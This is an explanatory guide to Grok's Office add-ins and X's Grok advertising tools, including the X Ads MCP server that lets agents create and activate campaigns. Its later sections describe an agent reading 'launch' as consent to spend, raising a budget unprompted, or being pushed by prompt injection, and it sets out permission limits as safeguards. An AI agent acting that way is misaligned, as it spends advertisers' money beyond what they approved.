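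When the allowance runs out, the paid features stop until the weekly reset. Ordinary chat and voice still work within Grok's free limits, but the add-ins probably stop, because they require a paid plan. Subscribers can wait, move to a bigger plan or buy extra credits. In July, credits started at $5 and expired after a year. Subscribers could also turn on automatic purchases, up to a monthly cap. xAI recommended a bigger plan for anyone who regularly ran out, because each action costs more with credits.

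SpaceXSI doesn't publish the size of the weekly allowance, so nobody outside the company can say how many workbook requests it covers. The prices that developers pay for Grok 4.7 give a rough idea of what makes a request expensive:

| Cells sent, at five tokens each | Tokens in | Tokens out | Developer price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 | $0.23 |
| 50,000 | 250,000 | 5,000 | $1.06 |

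The second request contains two and a half times as many cells but costs more than four times as much, because the company doubles its rates for the whole request once the input reaches 200,000 tokens. At these prices, $5 would pay for 21 of the smaller requests or four of the larger ones.

SpaceXSI hasn't said that it measures use of the add-ins this way, and Grok may read the same cells several times while working on one request. Still, a large request almost certainly uses more of the allowance than a small one. Selecting only the relevant columns saves money and limits what Grok receives.

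### Installing an add-in for yourself

To install either add-in, the user opens its Marketplace listing and signs in with the Microsoft account they use in Office. They then open the side panel and sign in with a Grok account.

At the second sign-in, someone who pays through X but signs in to Grok with Google may look like a free user, because the subscription belongs to the X account that bought it. xAI tells these subscribers to connect their X account in Grok's settings so the company can see that they have paid. Anyone asked to upgrade despite having a plan should check this connection before buying another.

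TechRadar reports that the Excel add-in works in Microsoft 365 versions of Excel, in Excel on the web and in Excel 2019 or later on the Mac. It doesn't list Excel 2019 on Windows, so people who bought a one-time Windows license may want to test the add-in before they subscribe.

SpaceXAI didn't list the Outlook versions it supports, but some limits come from Outlook itself. Outlook on Windows doesn't support add-ins for Gmail, Yahoo or iCloud accounts, according to Anthropic's instructions for its own Outlook add-in, which cite Microsoft. People who read Gmail in Outlook on Windows therefore can't use Grok beside those messages, whatever plan they have. In classic Outlook on Windows and in Outlook on the Mac, add-ins also need the reading pane to be open beside or below the message list, so a hidden pane may be the reason the Grok button is missing.

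SpaceXAI gave no regional limits for the add-ins on either listing. The delay to Grok 4.5 in the European Union, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reported, applied to the model rather than the add-ins. European users may have been able to install the Excel add-in and use it with an older version of Grok.

### Installing Grok for a company

An administrator can install Grok for other people through the "Integrated apps" page of the Microsoft 365 admin center. Microsoft's *Deploy and manage Office Add-ins through the integrated apps portal* gives the steps:

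1. Choose the add-in from the store and accept its permissions.
2. Assign it to the whole organisation, to particular users or groups, or only to the administrator.
3. Review the permissions again and give consent if the add-in needs it, which only a global administrator can do.
4. Finish the deployment and wait for the button to appear.

Microsoft says an add-in can take up to 24 hours to appear. Anthropic tells administrators to allow up to 72 hours for Claude's Outlook add-in, so a missing Grok button on the second day doesn't necessarily mean that the installation failed. Restarting Outlook may help.

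Microsoft recommends assigning add-ins to groups. If a company assigns Grok to its finance group, an accountant gets the add-in when they join the group and loses it when they leave. Microsoft also suggests starting with a few people.

The add-in doesn't include a Grok plan, so each person who uses it needs one, even if an administrator installs it for the whole office. In a 12-person office, Premium team seats for everyone cost $360 a month, while seats for only the three people who build budgets cost $90. Staff without company seats might sign in with their own subscriptions, which would usually put the company's data under Grok's consumer terms.

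This method also requires a Microsoft 365 or Office 365 business plan that includes online mailboxes, and it doesn't work for mailboxes on a company's own Exchange server. Administrators can't use it to install the Excel add-in on iPads.

The consent step also gives a clue to how Grok reaches a mailbox. An Exchange administrator, who manages a company's mail system, can normally deploy add-ins, but not ones that need a global administrator's consent to use Microsoft Graph. If Microsoft blocks an Exchange administrator from deploying Grok for Outlook for this reason, the add-in almost certainly uses Graph to read more than the open message. A successful deployment would be much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because Grok could ask for that access later, as Claude's add-in does.

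### Blocking Grok

An administrator who wants to keep Grok out has to change two settings, because Microsoft controls Outlook add-ins separately from the rest.

For Excel, Word and PowerPoint, the setting that lets staff install add-ins from the store is under "User owned apps and services" in the admin center. Turning it off blocks staff from installing any store add-in, but administrators can still deploy approved ones.

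To stop staff from installing Outlook add-ins themselves, the administrator removes certain roles from them in the Exchange admin center. The most important role for Grok is "My Marketplace Apps", which lets people install add-ins from the store. Anthropic notes that Microsoft gives everyone this role by default. If a company has changed only the Excel setting, its staff can therefore still install store add-ins in Outlook.

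Removing only a similar role, "My ReadWriteMailbox Apps", from staff who handle confidential mail probably wouldn't block Grok, because Grok's permission notice fits the lower level that covers only the open message.

Neither setting removes an add-in that an administrator has already deployed. Only that administrator or a global administrator can remove it. The settings also don't stop anyone from uploading a workbook to Grok's website or connecting Outlook there, so a company that bans Grok needs to deal with those routes too.

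### Copilot, Claude and ChatGPT

Alternatives to Grok's add-ins include Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is part of the Office programs; Anthropic's Claude add-ins, which work in a side panel like Grok's; and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Excel and separate link between ChatGPT and Outlook.

| Product | Access | Main functions | Approval of changes | Data terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok add-ins | Paid Grok or X plan, with fewer plans covering Excel | Formulas, charts and scenarios; mail summaries, drafts and sorting | The user sends each email; unclear for moving mail | Consumer or business terms, depending on the account |
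| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft plan that includes Copilot | Spreadsheet building and editing; help with mail and documents | The user can review and reverse spreadsheet edits | Microsoft's terms; existing permissions and sensitivity labels apply |
| Claude add-ins | Claude Pro, Max, Team or Enterprise | Spreadsheet work; mail summaries, drafts, sorting, search and scheduling | The user sends each email; Claude asks before some mailbox searches | For Outlook, deletion within 30 days, with exceptions |
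| ChatGPT | Excel product; Outlook plug-in for ChatGPT | Spreadsheet work; mail search, summaries and drafts | Not stated for the Outlook plug-in | Not stated for the Outlook plug-in |

Copilot is the obvious first choice for an office that already pays for it, because staff don't need another account and the office doesn't have to send data to another company under a separate contract. In Excel, it makes changes directly in the sheet, and users can review and reverse them, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft announces wave 3 of 365 Copilot with agentic AI*. It also follows the company's existing file permissions and sensitivity labels. These labels mark files or emails as confidential, for example, and can restrict how people use them. SpaceXAI doesn't mention sensitivity labels in its announcements or listings.

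The version of Copilot people get depends on their Microsoft plan. Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and OneNote now have a chat assistant that can see the open document, as Neowin's *Microsoft adds Copilot Chat to Office apps* reports. On home plans, including family plans, only the subscription's owner gets the AI features, according to Microsoft (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 became Copilot's preferred model in July, Quartz (2026) reported, and users can choose an Anthropic model for some editing.

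Anthropic's add-ins are the closest match to Grok's. Claude for Excel has been generally available on all paid plans since May 5, according to claudekit's *Claude for Microsoft 365* (2026), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's announcement. The Outlook version was in public beta then and is now also generally available on paid plans.

Anthropic explains Claude's approval rules in Outlook in much more detail than SpaceXAI explains Grok's. Claude asks for approval before it searches the mailbox by keyword or date, or lists more than 25 emails in one step. It can list up to 25 of the user's newest emails without asking, and over several steps it can read more than 25 in total. Users can also turn the search approvals off, so they are a useful check but not a firm limit on what Claude reads.

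Claude also warns the user before it adds someone who wasn't on the thread. It sorts unread messages into three groups: those for the user to handle, those for Claude to handle and those to archive. The user can archive the last group in one selection.

Businesses can also run Claude's Outlook add-in through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, in which case no mailbox content reaches Anthropic. SpaceXAI has not described a similar option for Grok.

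Claude's add-in also has limitations. It doesn't work with shared mailboxes, such as a sales team's common inbox. It doesn't apply any custom retention period a company has set for Claude, and its activity doesn't appear in Anthropic's audit logs for enterprise customers. Clearing the chat history in Outlook deletes only the copy on the user's computer. Anthropic keeps its copy for up to 30 days, or longer in some cases.

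OpenAI has a rival Excel product, ChatGPT for Excel, as TechRadar noted when Grok's add-in came out. For mail, OpenAI's *Outlook Email* describes a plug-in that lets ChatGPT search a user's messages, summarise threads and draft replies. A user can request, for example, the five emails that most need an answer that day. Because the plug-in works inside ChatGPT, it suits people who already work there better than those who want help within Outlook. OpenAI's description doesn't cover which plans include the plug-in, what needs approval or how long the company keeps the mail, so a business would have to find that out before using it.

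Grok's clearest advantage over these products is its access to posts on X, which matters little to someone who mainly updates budgets. People who already pay for a suitable Grok plan can try the add-ins at no extra cost. An office that already has Copilot or Claude would have reason to pay $30 per person for Grok only if it found that Grok worked better on the office's own files.

### Using Grok through Copilot

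Some companies can use Grok in Excel without SpaceXSI's add-in. Since September 2026, Copilot customers in Microsoft's Frontier programme have been able to choose Grok models in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The option is off by default, and Microsoft's data terms cover it.

The main difference between the add-in and Grok in Copilot is which company's contract applies. Suppose a payroll clerk wants to know why overtime rose in October. With the add-in, the clerk signs in to Grok, and the employees' names and hours go to SpaceXSI, whose terms restrict how business customers may send personal data. With Grok in Copilot, the employer relies on its agreement with Microsoft, so it shouldn't have to work out those restrictions with SpaceXSI.

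Microsoft first offered Grok in Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents, on different terms. When it added Grok 4.1 Fast, it told customers that the model ran outside Microsoft's systems and that they would have a separate relationship with xAI. It also promised that xAI wouldn't keep their data or train on it. Administrators can't assume that those terms apply in Excel, or that the newer terms apply in Copilot Studio.

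The Copilot option requires a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. It is offered through Frontier, a programme for experimental features that Microsoft warns may change, so it is a poor basis for a monthly report that has to work the same way every time. It also doesn't include Outlook, so someone who wants Grok's help with email still needs the add-in or the connector.

A company that has tested one of the two products should repeat the test on the other before relying on it, because the software around the model differs.

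Administrators also have to control the two products separately. Blocking store add-ins doesn't turn off Grok in Copilot, and leaving the Copilot option off doesn't stop an employee from installing the add-in. A company policy that allows or bans "Grok in Excel" should specify which product it covers.

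## What did X add to Ads Manager, and does the advice use the advertiser's own data?

In the July test, some advertisers could ask Grok for advice in Ads Manager, but X doesn't appear to have said whether Grok uses their campaign data to answer. It probably can, because X gave Grok access to campaign data in an earlier tool. An advertiser in the test could find out by asking Grok a few questions about a finished campaign.

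### What the test included

According to Social Media Today, besides the chat with Grok, X mentioned new tooltips (short notes explaining a setting) and ideas for ad creatives (the text, images and video that people see) in its notification. The ideas would appear "in-stream", which probably means while the advertiser is building the ad.

Fernandez describes the chatbot as an adviser that appears beside the campaign settings, with the advertiser making any changes. That description fits the notification. If it is right, a bad suggestion doesn't affect the campaign until the advertiser acts on it.

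X doesn't appear to have published a description of the test or announced a wider release since July. It could have given more advertisers access without an announcement, since Monique Pintarelli, its head of advertising, promised "a regular drop of new features" when X announced the rebuilt Ads Manager in April. The public evidence is still one image of a notification, and nobody seems to have published a conversation with the assistant.

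### The Grok tools of 2025

X had already put Grok into its advertising tools. It began releasing two features in phases on February 21, 2025, according to Goodwin's *X launches AI-powered tools that create ads, analyze campaigns*.

The first, Prefill with Grok, drafts an ad's text, picture and headline from a web address the advertiser enters. The advertiser can edit the text or swap the picture before using the ad. The draft depends on what the web page says, so if a shop's page still shows last month's sale price, the ad might too. Hutchinson (2026), in *X launches AI-powered ad creation option*, reports that X Lift, which X launched in October 2026, turns a business's web address into a campaign.

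The second feature, Analyze Campaign with Grok, uses data from a campaign that is already running to recommend changes to the creative and the targeting (who sees the ad). B&T's *Elon Musk's X rolls out gen AI advertising tools* quotes X's promise that Grok would "analyze your campaign performance and provide relevant insights".

### Ranking ads and advising advertisers

The Ads Manager rebuild that X began rolling out in April 2026 also covers the software that decides which ad each person sees. PPC Land (2026) reports that the new version has "modern retrieval and ranking systems". Retrieval picks a shortlist from all the ads that could fill a space, and ranking orders it.

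X says these systems understand users' behaviour better and match ads to what is happening on X at that moment. It calls part of this "semantic advertising", or matching an ad to the meaning of what someone is reading. For example, a running-shoe ad could appear among posts about a marathon even if none of them mentions shoes.

Ad platforms commonly rank ads by combining the price an advertiser offers with the chance that the user will click. If a shoe shop offers $0.20 a click and the system predicts that 0.4% of people will click, a thousand showings would bring in $0.80. A bookshop that offers only $0.10 a click but has a predicted click rate of 1% would bring in $1.00, so the bookshop wins the space. X didn't give a formula in its April announcement, so its system may weigh other things as well.

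The Grok assistant does a different job:

| | Ad ranking | Grok's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose an ad for a user | Answer an advertiser's question |
| When it happens | Whenever X has a space to fill | When the advertiser asks |
| Information needed | Users' behaviour, available ads and prices | The question, and possibly the advertiser's campaign data |
| Effect on a campaign | Automatic | None until the advertiser makes a change |

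The chatbot and the ad ranking system may use related technology. PPC Land notes that X's main feed already runs on a Grok-based model and suggests the new ad ranking may be similar. But a shared model wouldn't give the chatbot access to the ranking system's records. If an advertiser asks why an ad stopped appearing on Tuesday, Grok might give a plausible reason, such as stronger competition, with no way to check it.

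The two systems are easy to confuse when reading about the test. Social Media Today suggested that data on X's more than 550 million users would help xAI's tools match ads to likely customers. That argument is about targeting, and it doesn't show that Grok can see how much a particular advertiser spent last week.

Digiday's *X upgrades its ad platform in long overdue overhaul* (2026) reports that X was updating retrieval and ranking on a rolling basis and expected the full platform to be ready later in the year. If an advertiser followed Grok's advice in July and got more clicks in August, the increase might therefore have come from X's new ranking rather than from Grok's advice.

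### Can Grok see the advertiser's account?

Account-grounded advice is computed from the advertiser's own campaign data. For example, "Your 15-second video cost $0.09 a click last week and your 30-second one cost $0.21" is account-grounded if the numbers are real, while "Short videos often do well" is general advice that Grok could give anyone. Fernandez asked which kind X was offering and found no answer in the July report.

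Analyze Campaign with Grok is the best evidence that Grok can use account data. X had already solved the main technical problem in 2025, and it would be odd to release a new assistant that had access to less data than the old one. According to X's documentation, Grok and other AI agents can also read campaign data through a separate connection called Ads MCP.

The link to campaign data may not have carried over, though, because Analyze Campaign was a separate feature and X has since replaced the platform it was built for. Social Media Today described the notification as offering guidance on an advertiser's approach, which Grok could give from general knowledge. X might also start with a simple version in an early test. It still seems more likely than not that the advice uses the advertiser's own data, but advertisers can't be certain of it.

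Google has been much clearer about what data Ask Advisor, a similar assistant in its own advertising console, uses. The company says the assistant uses data from Google Ads and from Google Analytics, which measures website visits. Its help page also gives sample requests that can't be answered without the account's data, such as a report of the campaigns that grew fastest from one week to the next.

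The same help page also lists general questions, such as when to create a certain type of campaign. Grok can therefore give both general advice and advice based on the account's data, so an advertiser who confirms that Grok can read the account still has to check whether a particular recommendation uses that data.

### A test with one finished campaign

Fernandez suggests asking Grok something that only the account's data could answer. Cost per click works well because the advertiser can calculate it from an exported report.

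Suppose a shop paid $640 for a campaign at a CPM (the price of a thousand showings) of $0.64, X's average so far in 2026 according to figures in Digiday. The calculation is:

- $640 ÷ $0.64 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 showings
- 1,000,000 × 0.5% = 5,000 clicks
- $640 ÷ 5,000 = $0.128 per click, or about $0.13

The 0.5% click rate is an assumption for the example. The owner exports the report, then opens a new chat and asks, "What was the cost per click of my June campaign, from June 1 to June 14?" The question leaves out the spending and the number of clicks, because Grok could otherwise do the division without seeing the account.

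| Grok's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| $0.128 or $0.13 | Grok read the campaign data |
| A typical range for ads on X | Grok gave general information |
| A request to paste in the report | Grok can't see the data, at least in that chat |
| $0.16 | Grok may have used a different definition of a click |
| Some other exact figure | Grok used the wrong dates or campaign, or made the number up |

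Before dismissing the $0.16 answer, the owner should ask Grok which clicks it counted and compare that with the column headings in the report. If 4,000 of the 5,000 clicks led to the shop's website and the rest opened its profile on X, the cost per website click would be $640 ÷ 4,000, or $0.16, and both figures would be right.

This test works better on a finished campaign, because its totals have stopped changing. If the campaign is still running and the owner exports the report at noon and asks Grok at three, a difference between the figures may only reflect three hours of clicks.

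One correct answer could be luck, especially if $0.13 is close to a common price. Asking for the number of impressions on a particular day or the name of the ad with the fewest clicks makes a lucky guess much less likely.

The shop's owner can then test the advice itself by asking Grok what to change in each of two campaigns with opposite results. Suppose videos got a click rate of 0.8% and pictures 0.3% in the first campaign, and the reverse in the second. If Grok recommends more video both times and gives no reason specific to the second campaign, the advice is probably general, even though Grok can recite the account's numbers.

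### Why the right number can come with bad advice

Grok can report a campaign's cost per click accurately and still recommend a change that lowers sales, because the reported figure comes from the old ad and the recommendation is a prediction about a different one.

Suppose Grok notices the shop's 0.5% click rate and suggests a more exciting headline. The new ad gets more clicks, but many of them come from people who are curious and don't want to buy anything:

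| | Old ad | New ad |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $640 | $640 |
| Showings | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Clicks | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost per click | $0.128 | $0.08 |
| Share of clicks that lead to a sale | 1% | 0.5% |
| Sales | 50 | 40 |
| Advertising cost per sale | $12.80 | $16.00 |

The shop loses ten sales, but its cost per click falls by more than a third, so the advice looks like a success in any report that covers only clicks.

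Comparing sales before and after the change isn't enough either. Advertisers tend to ask for help after a bad week, and a bad week is often followed by a better one whatever they do. Holidays, a competitor's prices and X's changes to ad ranking can also affect sales.

A controlled comparison avoids most of these problems by running both ads at the same time. Before either ad runs, the shop or a testing tool randomly divides people into two groups. One group can see only the old ad and the other only the new one, with the same budget, dates and offer. The shop should set the length of the test in advance and count sales, or preferably profit, at the end.

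The random division matters because it happens before X's ranking system chooses who sees each ad. If the owner instead puts both ads in one campaign, the system may show the exciting headline to people who click a lot and the plain one to people who buy. The comparison would then partly measure the difference between the two audiences.

The test also needs enough sales. If the old ad produces 50 sales and the new one 60, the 20% difference could be chance, because two equally good ads would differ by at least that much about one time in three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement by the usual statistical standard, the shop would need about 430 sales from the old ad. At $12.80 a sale, that is about $5,500 for each group, or $11,000 in all. A shop that spends $640 on a campaign would do better to try Grok's suggestion cheaply and treat the result as a hint.

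A successful test would show that one suggestion worked for one shop. Almost any new ad might beat one that people have seen many times, so to find out whether Grok is a good adviser, the shop would also need to compare Grok's suggestions with an experienced colleague's.

All of this depends on accurate sales tracking, which was a weak point of X's April announcement. PPC Land noted that X hadn't answered a question about a conversions API, which lets an advertiser's server report sales to the ad platform when browsers block tracking. In June, X announced consolidated developer tools for its Conversion API, a link to Google Tag Manager for advertisers who don't write code, and a live dashboard for checking tracking, according to PPC Land's *X adds GTM integration and live diagnostics to its rebuilt Ads Manager* (2026). An advertiser should check the tracking before comparing ads, because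 unrecorded sales could make the better ad look worse.

### Cheap ads and lower revenue

X's advertising prices have fallen steeply. Digiday's figures come from the marketing agency Gupta Media:

| Platform and year | Average CPM | Showings for $640 |
|---|---|---|
| X, 2024 | $2.23 | 287,000 |
| X, 2025 | $1.05 | 610,000 |
| X, 2026 so far | $0.64 | 1,000,000 |
| TikTok, 2026 so far | $3.12 | 205,000 |
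| YouTube, 2026 so far | $3.82 | 168,000 |
| Instagram Reels, 2026 so far | $3.95 | 162,000 |
| Facebook, 2026 so far | $4.93 | 130,000 |

The average price of showing an ad on X fell by 71% in two years, and showing one on Facebook now costs almost eight times as much. A Facebook ad therefore has to produce almost eight times as many sales per showing to be equally good value. Some advertisers evidently think it does. Shamsul Chowdhury, who runs paid social advertising at the agency Zeno Group, told Digiday that X's returns had been "subpar" and that X had struggled with ads meant to produce an immediate response.

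These averages may not represent all of X's advertising. X's ad revenue rose by about 6% in 2025 while Gupta Media's average price fell by more than half. If that price applied to all its ads, X would have had to show more than twice as many. PPC Land also gives a much lower price, $0.39 in December 2024, for X ads sold through automated exchanges. The size of the fall is uncertain, but X's ads are clearly cheaper than its rivals'.

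Revenue figures are firmer, because SpaceX had to report them when it sold shares to the public. MediaPost took the annual figures from the company's filing, and Techdirt's *SpaceX’s Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter’s Ad Business* (2026) gives the half-year figures from a later one:

| Period | Ad revenue |
|---|---|
| 2021, before Musk bought the company | $4.5 billion |
| 2023 | $2.3 billion |
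| 2024 | $1.73 billion |
| 2025 | $1.84 billion |
| First half of 2025 | $870 million |
| First half of 2026 | $710 million |

The analyst Brian Wieser estimates that X's share of spending on social media ads has dropped from 10% to 1% (AdExchanger, 2026).

Forecasts of X's ad revenue have been too optimistic. The research company eMarketer forecast $2.26 billion for 2025, about 23% more than X earned. It also forecast $2.46 billion for 2026 and $2.64 billion for 2027. To meet the 2026 forecast, X needed to earn $1.75 billion in the second half of the year, about two and a half times what it earned in the first half. X's own estimate for 2025 was higher than eMarketer's, at $2.9 billion to $3.1 billion, but it may have included subscriptions and other income.

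SpaceX blames the 2026 decline on the move to the new advertising platform and also credits that platform with the recovery. On its August 4 earnings call, SpaceX (2026) linked a 7% rise in ad revenue between the first and second quarters to the overhaul. Techdirt finds it suspicious that the same project explains both the fall and the rise. Both explanations could be true, since a difficult move can lead to a better system, but the timing casts some doubt on the explanation for the decline.

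The quarterly figures in Engadget's *We just got our first real look at how small X's ad business is* show why. X earned $343 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $367 million in the second, compared with $426 million in the second quarter of 2025. Subtracting the $426 million from the total for the first half of 2025 leaves $444 million for the first quarter of that year. So about $101 million of the $160 million decline came in the first quarter, before X began the phased release in April. Preparations for the move might have hurt sales in those months, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

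The second-quarter rise is not evidence about the Grok assistant, because the quarter ended on June 30 and the first report of the test came on July 16.

### Why advertisers left and how many have returned

Better tools would address one of advertisers' complaints. Digiday reports that they considered Twitter's ad tools basic even before Musk bought the company, and that this made the platform easy to leave. Haley Feazell, a media director at the agency Mindgruve, said in 2024 that the platform had never been a major priority because its ads didn't perform competitively.

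The other main complaint is about brand safety, which means keeping a company's ads away from material that could damage its reputation. Grok added to the problem earlier in 2026 by generating sexualised images of women and minors, which led to investigations in Britain and Europe. Mark Byrne, who directs paid media at the agency Brave Bison, told Digiday that some advertisers also ask whether they want to be seen supporting a platform at all, a concern that a chatbot explaining campaign settings can do little to address.

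X says most large advertisers have come back. In January, Pintarelli said that 97 of the top 100 had returned and that some were spending more than before Musk's arrival. That could be true even if revenue stays low, because an advertiser counts as having returned however little it spends. According to B&T, X's head of marketing, Angela Zepeda, had earlier said that 70% of the advertisers who left had returned but were spending less. Pintarelli didn't give Digiday spending figures, so the reported revenue is the better measure of the recovery.

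SpaceX said in its share-sale filing that it planned to raise ad revenue per user and diversify X's advertisers, Social Media Today reports. An assistant could help with both, particularly among small businesses that can't afford an agency.

Those businesses are also the least likely to notice when advice benefits X more than it benefits them. X earns more when an advertiser raises its budget, whether or not sales increase. There is no evidence that X has told Grok to encourage spending, but a recommendation to spend more deserves more scrutiny than one to rewrite a headline. The shop's owner could ask Grok how many extra sales it expects from another $640. At the old ad's rate, the answer should be about 50. If each sale earns less than $12.80 before advertising costs, the shop would lose money on the extra spending.

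## Can Grok also create and run the campaigns?

In August 2025, Musk said advertisers "should be able to upload an ad and do nothing else" because Grok would handle the rest. A year later, X released X Ads MCP, which lets Grok and other AI agents create and start campaigns. The advertiser still has to set up the connection and fund the campaigns. X Lift, an easier tool that X launched in October 2026, can build a campaign from a web address, but the advertiser chooses the ads and sets the budget.

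### What Musk wanted to automate

Musk described the aim in a live audio session with advertisers, according to Digiday's *Elon Musk outlines AI-led Grok future for advertising on X*. Digiday took it to mean that Grok would replace the media buyer, the strategist and the account manager.

Part of the plan was ad ranking, which needs no work from the advertiser. Musk said Grok would match each ad to suitable users and that the match would improve the longer the ad ran. X's head of ad engineering, Roman Grachev, added that Grok was scoring how good each ad looked and that higher-scoring ads would cost less.

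An agent can use X Ads MCP to do the rest of the job itself. It can choose the audience, the bid and the budget, start the campaign, and change it if it does badly. X's other tools have done less. The Grok tools of 2025 drafted ads and suggested changes, and the July 2026 test offered advice. The Keyword's *X launches an AI powered ad platform for small and medium businesses* reports that X also gave some new advertisers a small-business platform that automated targeting and bidding.

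### How an agent connects

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard through which an AI agent finds and uses the tools of another service. Each tool does one job, such as listing campaigns or changing a bid. X runs the server that offers these tools, and the advertiser connects an agent to it:

1. The advertiser registers an app in X's developer console and turns on access to X's advertising interface.
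2. In Grok, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) or another program that supports MCP, the advertiser enters the server's address and the app's ID, then chooses the permissions.
3. The advertiser signs in to X and approves the connection. X issues an access token.
4. The agent gets a list of the available tools from the server.
5. When the advertiser makes a request, the agent chooses the tools and uses them in order.

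The advertiser doesn't have to write any code, but this setup is still demanding for a small shop. If the advertiser connects Grok and later signs in from Claude Code with the same app, X cancels Grok's access. To avoid this, X recommends registering a separate app for each program.

The agent can see every advertising account that the user can. If an agency employee manages accounts for 20 clients, an agent connected through their login can reach all 20. A login with access to only one account is safer.

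The server was probably open by Friday, August 21, although PPC Land (2026) gives the launch date as Monday, August 24, when X sent out its announcement. Social Media Today reported that X had launched the server on a Friday, and Musk promoted it on August 21 in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *X Ads goes agent-native, letting AI manage campaigns via chat* (2026).

### From 23 tools to 74

At launch, X listed 23 tools. Nine read accounts and campaigns, two reported results or estimated reach, two searched for targeting options, and ten made changes. By October, X's documentation covered 74 tools.

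In August, an agent could write a text post and promote it, but X listed no tools for managing pictures and videos or for building a custom audience from, say, a list of existing customers. The October version has both. It also lets an agent estimate an audience's size before spending anything and set up campaigns for mobile apps.

The biggest improvement is in sales tracking. PPC Land pointed out in August that none of the tools measured conversions, which are sales or other actions that result from an ad. An agent with only those tools might have chosen the exciting headline that got more clicks but fewer sales. In October, X said agents could create a website pixel, which is code that records visitors' actions, and use it for campaigns that aim at sales. The shop still has to install the pixel correctly on its website.

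### What each permission allows

The advertiser chooses from four permissions when connecting the agent:

| Permission | What it allows |
|---|---|
| ads.read | Reading campaigns and analysing results |
| ads.write | Creating, changing and activating campaigns |
| media.write | Uploading media and changing or deleting items in the media library |
| offline.access | Renewing access without another sign-in |

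An agent with ads.read but not ads.write permission can report that one video costs twice as much per click as another, but it cannot change the campaign. X enforces this limit on its server, so it holds even if a misinterpreted request or a prompt injection leads the agent to attempt a change.

Read-only access isn't the default, though. Grok's website fills in the permissions that X's server advertises, and X tells users to delete all but the ones they need. Claude Code also requests every permission the server advertises unless the user edits a settings file. Someone who clicks through the setup to get a weekly report may therefore give the agent permission to spend money.

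X recommends always including offline.access, because the agent otherwise loses its connection after about two hours. An advertiser who wants help setting up just one campaign may be better off without it, since the agent's access then ends on its own.

### Why the pause doesn't guarantee approval

X's server creates every new campaign and line item in a paused state, so neither can spend money until someone activates it. A line item, also called an ad group, is the part of a campaign that holds the bid, the targeting and the ads.

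The agent can also activate campaigns itself. The ads.write permission that lets it create campaigns also covers the activate_campaign and activate_line_item tools, so an agent can't be given permission to create campaigns but not activate them. X doesn't describe any approval step on its server between creating a campaign and activating it.

PPC Land describes the rule as requiring that users request activation, rather than the model inferring it. In practice, what counts as a request depends on how the model interprets the prompt. If the shop's owner types "Launch a campaign for our winter sale", the model could reasonably interpret "launch" as a request to activate the campaign, even though the owner may not have seen the ad yet.

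Some AI programs ask the user before they run a tool, or let the user block particular tools. Blocking the two activation tools would restore the approval step, but this depends on the program and its settings. Telling the agent "don't activate anything" is weaker, since the model could fail to follow it in a long conversation. The owner can also let the agent's access expire, review the paused campaign and start it by hand in Ads Manager.

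Google and Amazon launched their MCP servers with read-only access, while Meta allowed changes from the first day. PPC Land places X between these approaches because X's tools leave new campaigns paused. But Meta's *Ad creation and management* describes tools that also leave new campaigns paused and a separate tool to activate them, so X's design is now very close to Meta's.

### Changes to a campaign that is already running

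X says that "every write starts paused", but the specific rule covers only new campaigns and line items. An agent can also edit ones that are already running, and X doesn't mention a delay or an approval step for those edits. It's safest to assume they take effect immediately.

| Change to a running campaign | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Raising the daily budget | The campaign can spend more that same day |
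| Raising the bid | Each click may cost more |
| Removing targeting | The ad may reach people the advertiser never meant to pay for |
| Adding another post | A new ad may start running before anyone reviews it |
| Pausing | Spending stops, but the advertiser still owes for earlier clicks |

Suppose the shop's owner writes on Friday morning, "Make sure we don't run out of budget this weekend", and the agent raises the daily budget from $10 to $100. If the owner doesn't notice until Monday morning, the campaign may have spent $300 in three days, as much as the original budget allowed for a month.

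A line item with no targeting reaches all users worldwide, according to X's *Campaign Management*, a guide to the interface underneath these tools. If the only targeting setting is "United States" and the agent removes it to replace it with "Texas", the ad could run worldwide until the agent adds the new location, and could keep running worldwide if that step fails. The owner should have the agent pause the line item first, make the change, and read the settings back before reactivating it.

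### X's $10 example

X suggests a first test for new users. The advertiser asks for a paused campaign called "Test campaign" with a $10 daily budget, then a paused line item that aims for website clicks, bids $1 and targets users in the United States. The first four rows below cover that request, and the last two show what else the campaign needs before it can run:

| Step | Tools | State afterwards | Can it spend? |
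|---|---|---|---|
| Find a way to pay | list_funding_instruments | Nothing has changed | No |
| Create the campaign | create_campaign | Paused campaign | No |
| Create the line item | create_line_item | Paused line item with a $1 bid | No |
| Set the location | search_targeting_locations, add_targeting_criterion | Line item limited to the United States | No |
| Write and attach an ad | create_ad_post, promote_post | Ad attached to the paused line item | No |
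| Start the campaign | activate_campaign, activate_line_item | Active campaign | Yes |

After the first four steps, the advertiser has a budget, a bid and an audience, but no ad. Activating the campaign at this point shouldn't cost anything, because there is nothing to show. X requires ads for website clicks to contain a link or a website card, a clickable preview of the site.

The advertiser probably has to activate both the campaign and the line item, but X's guide is unclear. Its sample campaign comes back as paused, yet the guide activates only the line item before describing the campaign as running. It is therefore safer to assume that either activation tool can start spending.

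The agent can't add a credit card, because X doesn't allow that through its advertising interface. It can use a card already on the account, so an account without a payment method is a safe place to practise.

Once the campaign is running, the rough ceiling for 30 days is:

$10 a day × 30 days = $300

X counts days in the account's time zone. If a campaign with a $10 daily budget starts at noon and stops at noon 30 days later, it runs on 31 calendar dates and can spend up to $310. X normally spreads each day's budget over the day. An advertiser can choose faster delivery, which may use up the $10 by mid-morning but doesn't raise the daily budget.

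The maximum spend also depends on whether the agent sets the budget on the campaign or on each line item. In the example, the $10 daily budget is set on the campaign, but X's October documentation puts budgets on the line item. If the agent later adds a second line item with its own $10 daily budget, the two could spend $20 a day, or $600 in 30 days.

A campaign with a daily budget but no end date or total budget doesn't stop after 30 days. At $10 a day, it could spend $3,650 in a year. Asking for an end date and a total budget of $300 is safer, although an agent that still has ads.write could change both.

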